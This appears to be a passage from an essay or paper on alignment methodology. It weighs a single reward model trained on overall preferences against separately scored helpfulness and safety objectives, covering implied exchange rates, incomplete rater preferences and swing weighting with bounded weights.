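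On this view, we can't decide whether to give an answer from a helpfulness score of 3 and a harmfulness score of 2. But we can still judge that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better for humanity than explaining it. Developers should therefore ask raters which whole response is better in a stated respect, and train a single reward model on their choices. Separate scores combined by a fixed rule would fail on trade-offs nobody anticipated.

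Separately trained scores don't show how much of one objective is worth giving up for another, and a single reward model trained on overall preferences avoids having to reconcile their scales. But raters then have to make the trade-off themselves, nobody can inspect how they make it, and a product that needs a different balance needs new labels. The only direct comparison cited here also gives this approach little support. When Dai and colleagues trained a policy on overall preferences, it became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. They asked raters for a general preference, though, and a more specific question might have worked better.

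A common reply is that any consistent policy implies trade-offs anyway. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective supports part of this reply. Given a policy that can produce every response the reference policy can, we can work backwards to a reward that would have led to it:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

plus a constant for the prompt. Every such policy therefore acts as if each response had a single overall score, even if its developers never weighed one value against another.

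That overall score yields an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety only under further conditions. The score must depend only on how helpful and safe a response is. If it also depends on tone, two responses with the same helpfulness and safety can get different scores. Some gain in helpfulness must also make up for a given loss of safety, so no finite exchange rate exists if safety always comes first.

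Even when an exchange rate between objectives exists, it may vary. Fixed weights are appropriate only if a gain on one objective is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to watch for people who say "it depends" when asked to compare two criteria, because that answer suggests this condition fails. It would often fail for a chatbot, since extra detail is valuable in a safe answer but harmful in instructions for making a bomb.

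The reply also assumes that the people whose values the policy should follow can rank all the options. A policy assigns probabilities to answers even when its raters couldn't choose between them. Suppose raters can't decide between a cautious answer and a more informative one, and still can't decide after someone slightly improves the cautious one. They weren't indifferent, because the improvement would then have made them prefer the cautious answer. The policy's probabilities will still imply a precise exchange rate between caution and informativeness. So will the probabilities of a policy trained on safety scores that were doubled by accident. The reply therefore shows that trade-offs are hard to avoid, but it doesn't show that any particular trade-off is justified.

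Swing weighting answers part of the objection, because it asks people to compare particular answers instead of abstract values. It can also allow for incomplete preferences, as in a version Sahlin and co-authors describe, where people give bounds instead of exact values. Suppose the clinicians in the ibuprofen example will say only that clear instructions are worth between 30 and 60, with the warning at 100. A point of helpfulness is then worth between 7.5 and 15, and a point of safety is worth 50. If one answer leads by three points on helpfulness and trails by one on safety, its helpfulness lead is worth at most 45, so the safer answer scores higher under every permitted weight. If it leads by four points, that lead is worth between 30 and 60, and the clinicians' bounds don't determine which answer is better.
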